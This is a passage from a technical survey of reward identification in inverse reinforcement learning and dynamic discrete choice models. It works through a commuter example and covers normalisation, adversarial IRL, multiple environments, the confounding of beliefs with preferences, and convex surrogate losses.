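van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that knowing an average reward in each state works as well as knowing one action's reward. The analyst might have a second data set that records rewards for actions drawn from a known policy, and could then measure the average instead of assuming it. A more common choice is to make the rewards in each state sum to zero. For the commuter this gives 0.45 for going to Work or staying there and −0.45 for the other two actions, which erases the preference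 for Work over Home.

### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

Some predictions don't depend on the anchor. Suppose an employer pays the commuter a bonus worth 0.9 for each departure from Home. If we add 0.9 to that entry in either column of the table and solve the soft Bellman equation again, the commuter leaves on 78 per cent of occasions instead of 71. Both columns give this result because they still differ by the same potential shaping.

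Doubling the reward for leaving Home, by contrast, changes the prediction only under the wrong reward. The true reward is 0, so doubling it has no effect, but the wrong one rises from 0.9 to 1.8, which raises the predicted share to 78 per cent. The anchor therefore affects predictions about a percentage change to one action's reward, but not about a change of a known amount.

The economists Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) examined how the choice of normalisation affects predictions about public policies, and Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) extended the analysis to nearly every kind of prediction that applied work makes about a single decision-maker. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues also found that adding a known amount to rewards is no longer safe when several firms respond to one another.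 Rivals are part of each firm's environment, so when a subsidy changes their behaviour, it also changes the dynamics the firm faces, even if the physical world stays the same.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between two policies can also be recovered, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The analyst can even use log π(a|s) as the reward, without an anchor. For the commuter, going to Work and staying there then earns −0.34 at every step, or −3.4 in total, while staying at Home forever earns −12.4. The difference is 9, the same as under the true reward. The same approach predicts what the expert would do after losing some options, such as how a doctor would treat patients after the hospital withdraws a drug. It generally fails if the dynamics or the discount factor change, as with the locked door.

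*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) generalises the warning. If a prediction varies with an arbitrary normalisation, the data do not determine it, even though the software prints a single number. An analyst can report a range instead. For example, an analyst who knows only that going home from Work is worth between 0 and 1 can predict that the commuter tries the locked door between 50 and 71 per cent of the time. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) instead looks for the normalisation that makes a given prediction least sensitive to small errors in the assumed values.

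### Rewards that depend only on the state

Instead of fixing an action's reward, an analyst can assume, as Ng and Russell did, that the reward depends only on the state. r(s) is then the same for every action in a state, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

α log π(a|s) − α log π(b|s) = γ (E[V(s′) | s,a] − E[V(s′) | s,b])

The expert's choices now show how much the expert values the places they lead to. At Home, comparing going with staying gives a left-hand side of 0.9, so V(Work) − V(Home) = 0.9/0.9 = 1. The reward formula then makes r(Work) exactly 1 higher than r(Home). Only a constant remains unknown, and the analyst correctly predicts that the commuter will be indifferent to a locked door.

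The actions must lead to sufficiently different states. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if constant value functions are the only ones whose expected next value, in each state, is the same for every action. Suppose daytime states always lead to night-time states, and night-time states to daytime states, whatever the person does. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time reward leaves all decisions unchanged, because the 9 gained by day cancels the discounted 10 lost the following night, so we can't tell from the log whether the person prefers day or night.

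The assumption that reward depends only on the state is partly testable, because it usually gives more equations than unknowns. The commuter's choices at Work again imply a difference of 1. If the commuter stayed at Work 80 per cent of the time, those choices would imply a difference of about 1.5, and no state-only reward would fit the behaviour in both places. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because the wrongly anchored reward, which depends on the action, produces exactly the same behaviour.

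### What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recovers

The best-known machine-learning method built on this assumption is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains two programs against each other. A classifier, called the discriminator, tries to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learning policy, and the policy tries to produce transitions that the classifier takes for the expert's. The classifier gives each transition a score with a fixed form:

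f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where π is the current learning policy. Including π(a|s) in the denominator keeps an action from looking expert merely because the learner takes it often, or only when it does. With α = 1, the policy's training signal is f − log π(a|s), so it maximises f plus the entropy bonus.

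If training reaches its exact optimum, the policy matches the expert and the classifier can do no better than guess, so its estimate is one half. That means exp f = π(a|s), so f equals log π(a|s), the expert's advantage. Kang points out that f then contains no information beyond the choice frequencies. Recovering the reward depends on whether f splits into g and h in only one way.

When each action has a certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as the score. Let Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) be the error in the potential. Setting the two expressions equal gives

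g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible transition. If a state has two possible successors, Δ must be the same at both, since nothing else in the equation changes. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c. The method has then found the reward up to a constant.

The argument fails without any one of its four conditions:

- **A state-only reward.** If g may depend on the action, the analyst can choose any h and let g absorb the difference.
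- **Deterministic dynamics.** The score depends on the next state that actually occurred, while the advantage depends on the average over next states. With unreliable trains, a failed trip and a deliberate stay both begin and end at Home, so they get the same score, although the commuter chooses the two actions with different probabilities. No g and h can match the advantage.
- **Connected transitions.** If the states fall into separate groups, as with day and night, Δ can take a different constant in each.
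- **An exact optimum.** If training stops early, the score reflects the current contest between the classifier and the policy, not the expert's advantage.

Zhan and colleagues (2024) replaced h(s′) with its estimated average, which lets the score match the advantage when outcomes are random. As Kang explains, the split is still ambiguous unless the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Cao and colleagues also found that the original theorem's requirement on the actions was imprecise. With only one action, for instance, the transitions can connect every state while the behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

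The adversarial method also has to run its learning policy to generate transitions, which requires a simulator when the data is a fixed log. The state-only assumption does not require this, because the analyst can solve the equations in the previous subsection from counts.

### Observing the expert under two sets of conditions

A second set of observations can replace these assumptions about the reward. Suppose the commuter keeps the same tastes but becomes less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the true reward, the commuter now leaves Home 62 per cent of the time, down from 71. Under the wrongly anchored reward, the share stays at 71 per cent because the commuter enjoys setting out itself, whatever happens later. We can therefore use the new observations to tell apart two rewards that fit the original observations equally well.

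In general, each log gives its own expression for the same reward, with its own policy, dynamics, discount factor and unknown values v₁ or v₂. Subtracting one expression from the other eliminates the reward:

(v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′) | s,a]) − (v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′) | s,a]) = α log π₂(a|s) − α log π₁(a|s)

With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations and 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that two logs determine the reward up to a constant when v₁ or v₂ is constant in every solution of the equations with zero on the right-hand side. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a check that a computer can run. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations' coefficients has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.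 The rank is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. With one policy, at γ = 0.95, they reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly from six starting points but got the reward wrong. Adding a second policy, at γ = 0.25, let them recover the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank in all 100 of their random problems. They also found it in a grid of 100 squares with two environments, where a random move replaced the chosen one 40 per cent of the time in one and 20 per cent in the other.

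Passing the rank test is not enough if the two settings are nearly alike. If the commuter's second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the matrix would still pass, but the share leaving Home would fall only from 71.1 to 70.9 per cent. Even if the first share were known exactly, the second log would need about 200,000 visits to Home for that gap to reach twice its sampling error. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make a rank-deficient matrix appear to pass, so Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that grows with those errors.

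For some problems, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is the case whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, one that the expert's actions don't affect, such as the weather. Adding 100 to the commuter's reward on every rainy day never changes a decision, because the commuter can't affect the rain. This ambiguity is harmless for planning a commute, but it matters for deciding whether the commuter should move to a drier city.

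The larger example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. It has 400 states, so the rank should be 799, but two environments that differed only in the volatility of productivity gave a rank of 552. Part of the shortfall comes from the exogenous productivity, and part arises because capital responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so reward shaping based only on capital fits both experts.

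Even so, every reward that fitted both experts led to the right behaviour in a third environment with much higher volatility. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens if and only if watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow the reward any further. In another test, on a windy grid, four experts facing different winds were enough to predict behaviour under any other wind distribution, although the reward remained undetermined.

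Assumptions about the reward can also make up for environments that are too similar. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the same two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

Both methods assume that the two experts have the same reward. If the less patient commuter is really a second person who dislikes travelling, the analyst will mistake a difference in taste for a difference in patience. Having more equations than unknowns gives some protection, because the equations may have no common solution if the rewards differ. The analyst must also know both discount factors.

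### Choosing the environments

An analyst who controls the environment can look for settings where the expert's behaviour will be most informative about the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses one environment at a time from a fixed list and asks the expert for a demonstration there. They assume that the expert follows a softmax policy with a known noise level and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

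The method measures how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if each combination of reward weights changed slightly. If the behaviour would stay the same, demonstrations in that environment give no information about that combination. The learner warms up by cycling through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the combinations that are still most uncertain. After the warm-up, the upper bound on the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. In environments outside the list, an extra error can remain from anything that no listed environment reveals.

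In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A softmax expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows the other squares are equally good.

Villin and colleagues also built lists of ten artificial environments and tested the results in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. The environments in a "uniform" list all differ from one another to a similar degree, while an "arbitrary" list contains some near-duplicates and some unusual environments.

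| Method | Uniform list | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped much more on the arbitrary list, where cycling wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. Skipping the warm-up worked best, even though the guarantee depends on the warm-up. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from one environment did worse than copying the expert when the dynamics changed, which is a risk for anyone with a single log. All the experts were simulated, in problems with at most 49 states.

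### Deadlines and rewards that rarely change

A deadline can provide much of the same information as a second environment. Suppose the commuter's process ends after two steps, with nothing to gain afterwards. Choices on the last step then depend only on immediate reward. The commuter stays or goes with equal probability on that step, which shows that neither action has a higher immediate reward than the other. One step earlier, the commuter leaves Home 71 per cent of the time, which must be because of the reward available at Work on the next step.

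Kim and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random dynamics. The reward must stay the same over time, the analyst must know the reward at the end, and the actions must allow sufficiently varied routes through the states. The analyst also needs many complete runs by the expert, because the expert's policy depends on the time left.

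If the reward can change at every step, the full ambiguity returns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, limit it by preferring simple explanations. One version looks for the reward sequence with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the deadline, where the future value is zero, and keeps the reward constant for as long as a constant reward can explain the policy. Then it records a change and starts a new interval. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of changes.

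The method needs a very large amount of data. In a test on a grid of 25 squares with 50 time steps, the expert's preferences changed five times. The method recovered all five changes from the expert's exact policy or from 8 million demonstrations. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million demonstrations and only 1.1 with 200,000, so shifting preferences can look stable when there is too little data.

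The other version assumes that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few unknown features. Such rewards form a low-rank matrix when each time step is a column. Minimising rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a convex surrogate. Given the exact policy on an open grid, it recovered a reward that predicted behaviour well on two altered grids, one with added barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. These predictions were closer to the true reward's than those of two earlier methods. Like the search for the fewest changes, this method favours simple rewards, and a real person's reward may not be simple.

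### Finding a second environment in a single log

Someone with one fixed log can use anchors, state-only rewards and preferences for simplicity, and can also use a deadline if the recorded decisions had one. Active choice is impossible because it needs an expert who will give new demonstrations. Comparing environments is possible only if conditions changed during the period the log covers. Rolland and colleagues suggest that in economics and finance, where conditions change constantly, one expert who adapts to the changes can stand in for several experts.

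Suppose the commuter's log includes a period of engineering works, when only 40 per cent of attempts to leave Home succeeded. Under the true reward, the commuter tries to leave 65 per cent of the time during the works, down from 71, because trying is less worthwhile. Under the wrongly anchored reward, the figure stays at 71 per cent, because each attempt gives a reward of 0.9 whether or not the train arrives. The analyst can split the log at the start of the works and treat the two parts as separate environments, which in this case is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

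This works only if the commuter knew about the disruption. A commuter who still believed the trains were reliable would have kept trying 71 per cent of the time, and the analyst would have concluded that they enjoy setting out.

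## Separating what the expert wants from what the expert believes

The results so far assume that the expert knows the dynamics. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. It is convenient because the analyst can estimate the real dynamics by counting the next states in the log, then assume the expert expected the same. But people choose based on what they expect to happen, and they can be wrong. Without the assumption, the next states are evidence only about the real dynamics, and only for actions the expert took. Evidence about the expert's beliefs has to come from the choices, which also depend on the reward.

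### How a belief can pass for a preference

Suppose two people each choose between a gamble and a sure payment that both value at 7. The first values the gamble's prize at 10 and believes the chance of winning is 0.8. The second values the same prize at 20 but believes the chance is only 0.4. Both therefore value the gamble at 8. If α = 1, both take it 73 per cent of the time, and an analyst can't tell them apart however often they choose. Their choices would differ if someone told them that the true probability was 0.6. The first person would then value the gamble at 6 and take it 27 per cent of the time, while the second would value it at 12 and take it more than 99 per cent of the time.

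Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same trade-off exists in any Markov decision process. Write b(s′|s,a) for the dynamics the expert believes in and E_b for an average taken under those beliefs. The soft Bellman equation, rearranged, gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E_b[V(s′) | s,a]

Now replace b with any other beliefs b′, keep Q and V as they were, and change the reward to

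r′(s,a) = r(s,a) − γ (E_b′[V(s′) | s,a] − E_b[V(s′) | s,a])

Q still solves the Bellman equation, so the policy is the same. Any belief about the dynamics can therefore be paired with a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

If the commuter hasn't heard about the engineering works, an analyst who assumes that the commuter knows the true odds has to add 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54 to the reward for setting out, where 0.6 is how far the commuter overestimates the chance of success and 1 is the extra value of being at Work. Anchor actions don't prevent this error, because a false belief and a taste for setting out imply the same rewards for staying at Home and for going home from Work. An announcement about the works would help tell the two apart, because an uninformed commuter would then set out less often, while one who already knew and enjoyed setting out would carry on as before.

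With 100 states and 5 actions, the choice probabilities provide 400 independent numbers. The reward has 500 entries, and the beliefs have 49,500.

### Patience as a third unknown

The discount factor enters the soft Bellman equation only as a multiplier on the future value the expert expects, so impatience can be indistinguishable from a belief that the process might end. An expert with γ = 0.9 who believes there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that the process will end, with no reward afterwards, behaves exactly like an otherwise identical expert with γ = 0.81 who expects it to continue forever.

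A larger reward can also offset greater impatience, even when the reward depends only on the state. The commuter with γ = 0.9 gains 1 from each step at Work. A commuter with γ = 0.45 who gains 2 from each step there leaves Home just as often, because 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 × 1.

To separate patience from reward, an analyst needs situations in which the same reward arrives after different delays. Suppose pressing a button brings no immediate reward or penalty, and its only effect is to deliver a prize worth x. The prize arrives at the next step in one room and one step later in another. With α = 1, the log odds of pressing are γx in the first room and γ²x in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives γ, whatever the prize is worth. If x = 1 and γ = 0.9, the person presses 71 per cent of the time in the first room and 69 per cent in the second. This assumes the person believes both prizes will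 arrive, since someone who doubted the later delivery would also press less often in the second room.

Rawat and Rust cite two general results on identifying the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2020) proved that it is identifiable under rational expectations if the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. In most applied work, the analyst assumes a value for the discount factor.

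### The tennis server

If the analyst knows the reward, they can use the expert's choices to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of a professional tennis server, whose reward is plausibly 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen, Rust et al., 2024) studies whether servers aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The state consists of the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of recent first serves. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance of then winning the point.

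Anderson and colleagues found very little noise in the serving decisions, so a server who mixes the three directions must believe that they offer nearly equal chances of winning. For most of the top players, the results of the serves suggest that the chances differ more than that. If Nadal had chosen the best direction at every point against Djokovic, and Djokovic had not adapted, Nadal would have won about 92 per cent of his service games instead of 71. Anderson and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to false beliefs about the two players' strengths, and much less to failing to work out the best response.

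The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Nadal won 79 per cent of his service games against Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, his choices imply beliefs under which he would win only 64 per cent. If he was thinking only about the current point, they imply 81 per cent. Using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, Anderson and colleagues preferred whole-game planning for only one of ten pairs of players. So even when the reward is known, the analyst has to choose a planning horizon before inferring beliefs.

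These estimates are also a compromise between what the server seems to believe and what was true, because one set of probabilities has to fit both the directions the server chose and the outcomes of the serves.

The assumption that servers care only about winning is itself open to question. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same public archive of tennis matches but makes the opposite assumption, that servers optimise perfectly and may care how they win. The decision in this study is how much risk to take. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss, while a safe one tends to start a rally. Dupuy's server maximises

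chance of winning the point + (w − 1) × chance of winning it in a rally

where w is the value of winning through a rally relative to winning with a single shot. For 119 of 151 players the estimate of w is above 1, and for 76 of them the difference is statistically significant. Dupuy concludes that most players give up some chance of winning for the pleasure of a rally. Without this taste, they would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve, and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would be $33,000 higher.

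A false belief would produce the same serves. A player who wants only to win but overestimates the chance of winning a rally by a factor of w maximises the same expression as Dupuy's player. With w = 1.1, an analyst can't distinguish a player who values rally wins 10 per cent more from one who expects to win a rally on 33 per cent of serves that land in when the true figure is 30 per cent. Dupuy supports the first explanation with players' statements about enjoyment and with reports that top players spend about 90 per cent of their practice on rallies. The statements are useful because they are evidence separate from the players' choices, but overconfidence about rallies would explain the practice time roughly as well.

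### Fitting rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics as three unknowns. Their method looks for the values that maximise the log-likelihood of the whole log:

Σ [log π(a|s) + log p(s′|s,a)]

The policy π solves the soft Bellman equation for the current reward and beliefs, while p is the real dynamics. The method starts with a simple estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions. It then repeatedly solves for Q, computes how Q changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to improve the fit.

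If the believed and real dynamics have separate parameters, the second term provides no information about beliefs, so the first has to determine both beliefs and reward, which is the ambiguous problem again. If the analyst assumes that the expert's beliefs are correct, both terms share one set of dynamics, and the expert's choices become evidence about transitions that never occurred in the log. For example, if an expert always walks around a patch of ice, the ice may be slippery. Herman and colleagues report that this approach gives more accurate rewards and dynamics from less data in a synthetic problem and a transfer task. But as Wei and colleagues point out, it can't in general recover the expert's reward without further assumptions, since the expert may simply dislike walking on ice.

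Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid the ambiguity by working in two stages. They first infer a person's internal model of the dynamics from the person's actions in tasks with known rewards. They then use that model to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In the first stage, they fit a separate Q-function for each task but one internal model for all of them. They maximise the likelihood of the person's actions while penalising Q-functions that violate the soft Bellman equation under that model. The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed and that the analyst knows the real dynamics.

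One task with a known reward is usually not enough to identify a person's beliefs about the dynamics. If the person is trying to reach a target, a model in which every action leads straight to the target can explain whatever they do. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain different behaviour. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that the person's error is to mistake one action's effect for another's. In simulations with users who misunderstood the dynamics, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards when it assumed the users knew the real dynamics, but it learned accurate ones when given the inferred beliefs. The method could in principle work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that the beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

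They also tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics did. For each key press, the program used these beliefs to infer where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would actually bring it closest to there.

Recent theoretical work gives conditions under which this kind of inference must succeed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's policy. The model's error shrinks as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial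 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise their choices and agents that can't observe the full state. The error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. Estimates are less accurate for randomised agents than for deterministic ones, whereas noise in the expert's choices helps when inferring rewards.

Both results require an agent to which someone can assign many goals. A fixed log usually shows an expert pursuing one goal, which the analyst doesn't know. The guarantee also covers only competent agents, whose beliefs must be close to the truth, so it doesn't help find an expert's mistakes.

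### How assumed accuracy turns into pessimism

Wei and colleagues keep both the reward and the beliefs unknown but add a prior assumption about how accurate the beliefs are. Their method maximises the average over the log of

log π(a|s) + λ log b(s′|s,a)

The second term rewards beliefs that predict the recorded next states, and λ sets its weight. A large λ means the analyst is confident the expert understands the environment. With λ = 1, the expression is the same as Herman and colleagues' likelihood when the believed and real dynamics are identical.

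When λ is small, both the reward and the beliefs are free to make the expert's actions look good. The fitted dynamics tend to be too optimistic about where those actions lead. When λ is large, the method instead becomes pessimistic about everything outside the log. To see why, set α = 1 and write the log-probability of a choice as an advantage:

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E_b[V(s′) | s,a] − V(s)

Add this up along the expert's path, discounting each later step by another factor of γ. Each step contributes the value the expert expected to reach next, and the following step subtracts the value of the state the expert actually reached. If the beliefs are correct, these terms cancel on average, leaving only the value of the starting state. In general, with E_p for averages under the real dynamics, the sum has three parts:

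- the expected discounted reward along the expert's path
- minus the expected value of the starting state, V(s₀)
- plus the discounted sum of γ(E_b[V(s′)] − E_p[V(s′)]), the amount by which the expert overestimates what comes next

A large λ forces the beliefs to match the real dynamics wherever the log has data, so the third part nearly vanishes. The first part doesn't depend on the beliefs, because it adds up rewards along a recorded path. Changing the beliefs can therefore improve the fit only by lowering V(s₀), the most that a planner could achieve from the start in the believed world. The data constrain the beliefs about recorded actions, so the method lowers V(s₀) by making unrecorded actions lead to bad outcomes in that world. The learner meanwhile looks for the best policy there, so it plans against the worst dynamics consistent with the log, without the separate penalty for uncertain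 dynamics that other offline methods add.

If a doctor always prescribes a drug, for example, a method of this kind will tend to infer dynamics in which patients do very badly without it. A planner using those dynamics will keep prescribing the drug, which is a sensible precaution when nobody has tried the alternative. But the inferred dynamics are not evidence that the doctor expects patients to do very badly without the drug. The doctor may think it helps slightly, or may prescribe it out of habit.

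### What the method achieved

Wei and colleagues first tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, where the expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed the reward as the probability that each square was the goal, which should be 1 for the far corner. The method gave that corner 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5, and 0.41 with λ = 10. A two-stage method, which estimated the dynamics first and then held them fixed, gave it 0.36. With λ = 0.001, the estimated dynamics also included diagonal moves that the grid didn't allow, mostly toward the goal. Raising λ reduced these errors, but even the best setting put more than half the probability on the wrong squares.

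The larger test used three robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with three data sets for each. The method received 10 expert runs and a separate collection of transitions for learning the dynamics. It had a general version and a simpler one designed for large λ. They outperformed the competing methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, where the transitions covered little of the expert's route, a method with an explicit penalty did clearly better, probably because the worst-case dynamics were too pessimistic. The general version usually scored higher than the simpler one but was less stable in training.

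These scores measure how well the robots moved, not whether the method recovered the expert's reward or beliefs. An analyst with only one log would also lack the separate set of transitions.

### What errors in the dynamics can cost

Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learner's performance can differ from the expert's in the real environment. Let J be the expected discounted return, including the entropy bonus. Then

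|J(learner) − J(expert)| ≤ ε_π/(1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max √(2ε_p)/(1 − γ)²

The policy error ε_π is the average of −log π(a|s) over the expert's choices, where π is the learner's policy. It is large when the learner gives low probability to what the expert did. The dynamics error ε_p measures how much the believed next-state probabilities differ from the real ones. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real probabilities to the believed ones, averaged over the states and actions the expert visits. R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. C is an upper limit on how much more often the learner visits any state and action in the believed world than the expert does in the real one.

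Errors in the dynamics can do much more damage when future rewards count heavily. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the policy term by 10 and the dynamics term by 110, if the errors and the other constants stay the same. The dynamics term grows faster because a mistaken transition distorts the whole value of the state it leads to, and the learner relies on such values at every step, while a mistaken policy does its damage one step at a time. The dynamics term is proportional to the square root of ε_p, so halving it requires cutting ε_p to a quarter.

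The bound is more useful for comparing these effects than as a numerical guarantee. Even a perfect copy of a softmax expert has a positive ε_π, because the expert's own choices are unpredictable. For a perfect copy of the commuter, the policy term would be about 6, even though the true difference in performance would be zero. If the learner takes an action that the expert never took, no finite C exists, so the bound gives no guarantee.

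### What "recovering the dynamics" can mean

"Recovering the dynamics" can mean recovering those of the real environment, those the expert believes in, or a model that is merely useful for planning. An analyst can recover the real transition probabilities for states and actions that the data cover well, and can check them by predicting next states in held-out data. Recovering beliefs requires outside knowledge of what the expert wants, as with Reddy and colleagues' practice tasks, or an assumption about it, as in tennis. The natural check is to correct the expert's supposed mistake and see whether their behaviour changes as predicted. With a large λ, Wei and colleagues' dynamics match the real ones on the data and are pessimistic elsewhere. If a robot performs well using these dynamics, that supports their use for planning but doesn't show that any expert believes them.

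When the expert's beliefs differ from reality, an analyst who wants to help the expert needs to know both. To infer the uninformed commuter's reward correctly, the analyst has to assume, as the commuter does, that the trains are reliable, but the plan has to account for the trains succeeding only 40 per cent of the time. If a bus is otherwise just as good and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a planner that used the commuter's beliefs would keep choosing the train. A planner that combined the commuter's reward with the real dynamics would take the bus.

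## Choosing a training loss: what convex surrogates fix and what they do not

An analyst estimates a reward by searching by computer for the one with the smallest loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate reward fits the log. The obvious loss is the number of recorded actions that the reward fails to predict, but this count is very hard to minimise. Many methods therefore minimise a bowl-shaped function instead, called a convex surrogate loss. We assume at first that both the analyst and the expert know the dynamics, to keep the choice of loss separate from the problem of beliefs.

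### Counting wrong predictions

The softmax commuter leaves Home on 71 per cent of occasions. Let g be the value of going minus the value of staying, and suppose an analyst tries different values of g, each time predicting the action with the higher value. If g is above zero, the analyst predicts going and is wrong on the 29 per cent of occasions when the commuter stays, whereas any g below zero gives an error rate of 71 per cent. The error rate is the same at g = 0.001 as at g = 1,000. Most optimisation methods measure the slope of the loss and move downhill, but here the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump at g = 0, where it is undefined.

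When a reward has many parameters, the count also stays constant until a predicted action changes, and then it jumps. The analyst may have to search an enormous number of regions where the count is constant.

Operations researchers meet the same difficulty in inverse optimisation, which means inferring an objective from observed decisions. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq proposed in 2018 to minimise the squared distance between the predicted decision and the observed one. If we code each action as a list of zeros with a single 1, every wrong prediction has a squared distance of 2, so this loss is twice the number of wrong predictions. Li, Wu and Mao (2025) point out in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* that the loss is neither convex nor differentiable. Aswani and colleagues minimised it by trying every point on a grid, which is practical only for small problems,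 because a grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has 10 billion points.

### Comparing the expert with the best achievable

The suboptimality loss replaces the count with the amount of reward the expert appears to have missed:

L(r) = (best achievable total reward under r) − (total reward the expert collected under r)

For any fixed policy, the total is linear in r because it sums each entry of the reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it. The best achievable total is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, like the upper outline of a set of crossing straight lines. Subtracting the expert's total, which is linear, leaves a convex function. The slope is also easy to compute. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, show that it is the best behaviour under the current reward minus the observed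 behaviour.

The loss is never negative, and it is always zero for the zero reward. If the expert is exactly optimal, the loss is also zero for the true reward, so the analyst has a chance of finding it, but not if the expert is noisy. At Home, the best achievable value relative to staying is g when g is positive and 0 otherwise, while the commuter collects 0.71g on average. The loss is therefore 0.29g for positive g and 0.71|g| for negative g, so its only minimum is at g = 0, however long the log is.

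An analyst can rule out the zero reward, for example by requiring the entries to be non-negative and sum to one, as Bärmann and colleagues did in 2017. But a low suboptimality loss still means only that the reward explains past choices well. Sakaue and colleagues contrast it with the estimate loss, which is how much the expert would lose, under their true objective, by choosing what is optimal under the inferred one. The estimate loss usually matters more to the expert, but it can't be computed from the log because it depends on the unknown true objective. However, Bärmann and colleagues proved that an online method, which updates its guess after each new decision by an optimal expert, drives the average of the two losses combined to zero.

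### Requiring a margin

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) required the expert's behaviour to score better than the alternatives by a margin. A follow-up, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006), describes the aim as making the teacher's examples score better than any other policy by an amount that grows with how different the other policy is. For example, a path that differs from the expert's in one turn has to score slightly worse, and a path in the opposite direction much worse.

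In the loss, this means giving each alternative a bonus equal to its required margin before taking the maximum. With a margin of 1 and a single choice, a recorded departure adds a loss of 1 − g, or zero if g is above 1. A recorded stay adds 1 + g, or zero if g is below −1. Averaged over the commuter's log, the loss between −1 and 1 is

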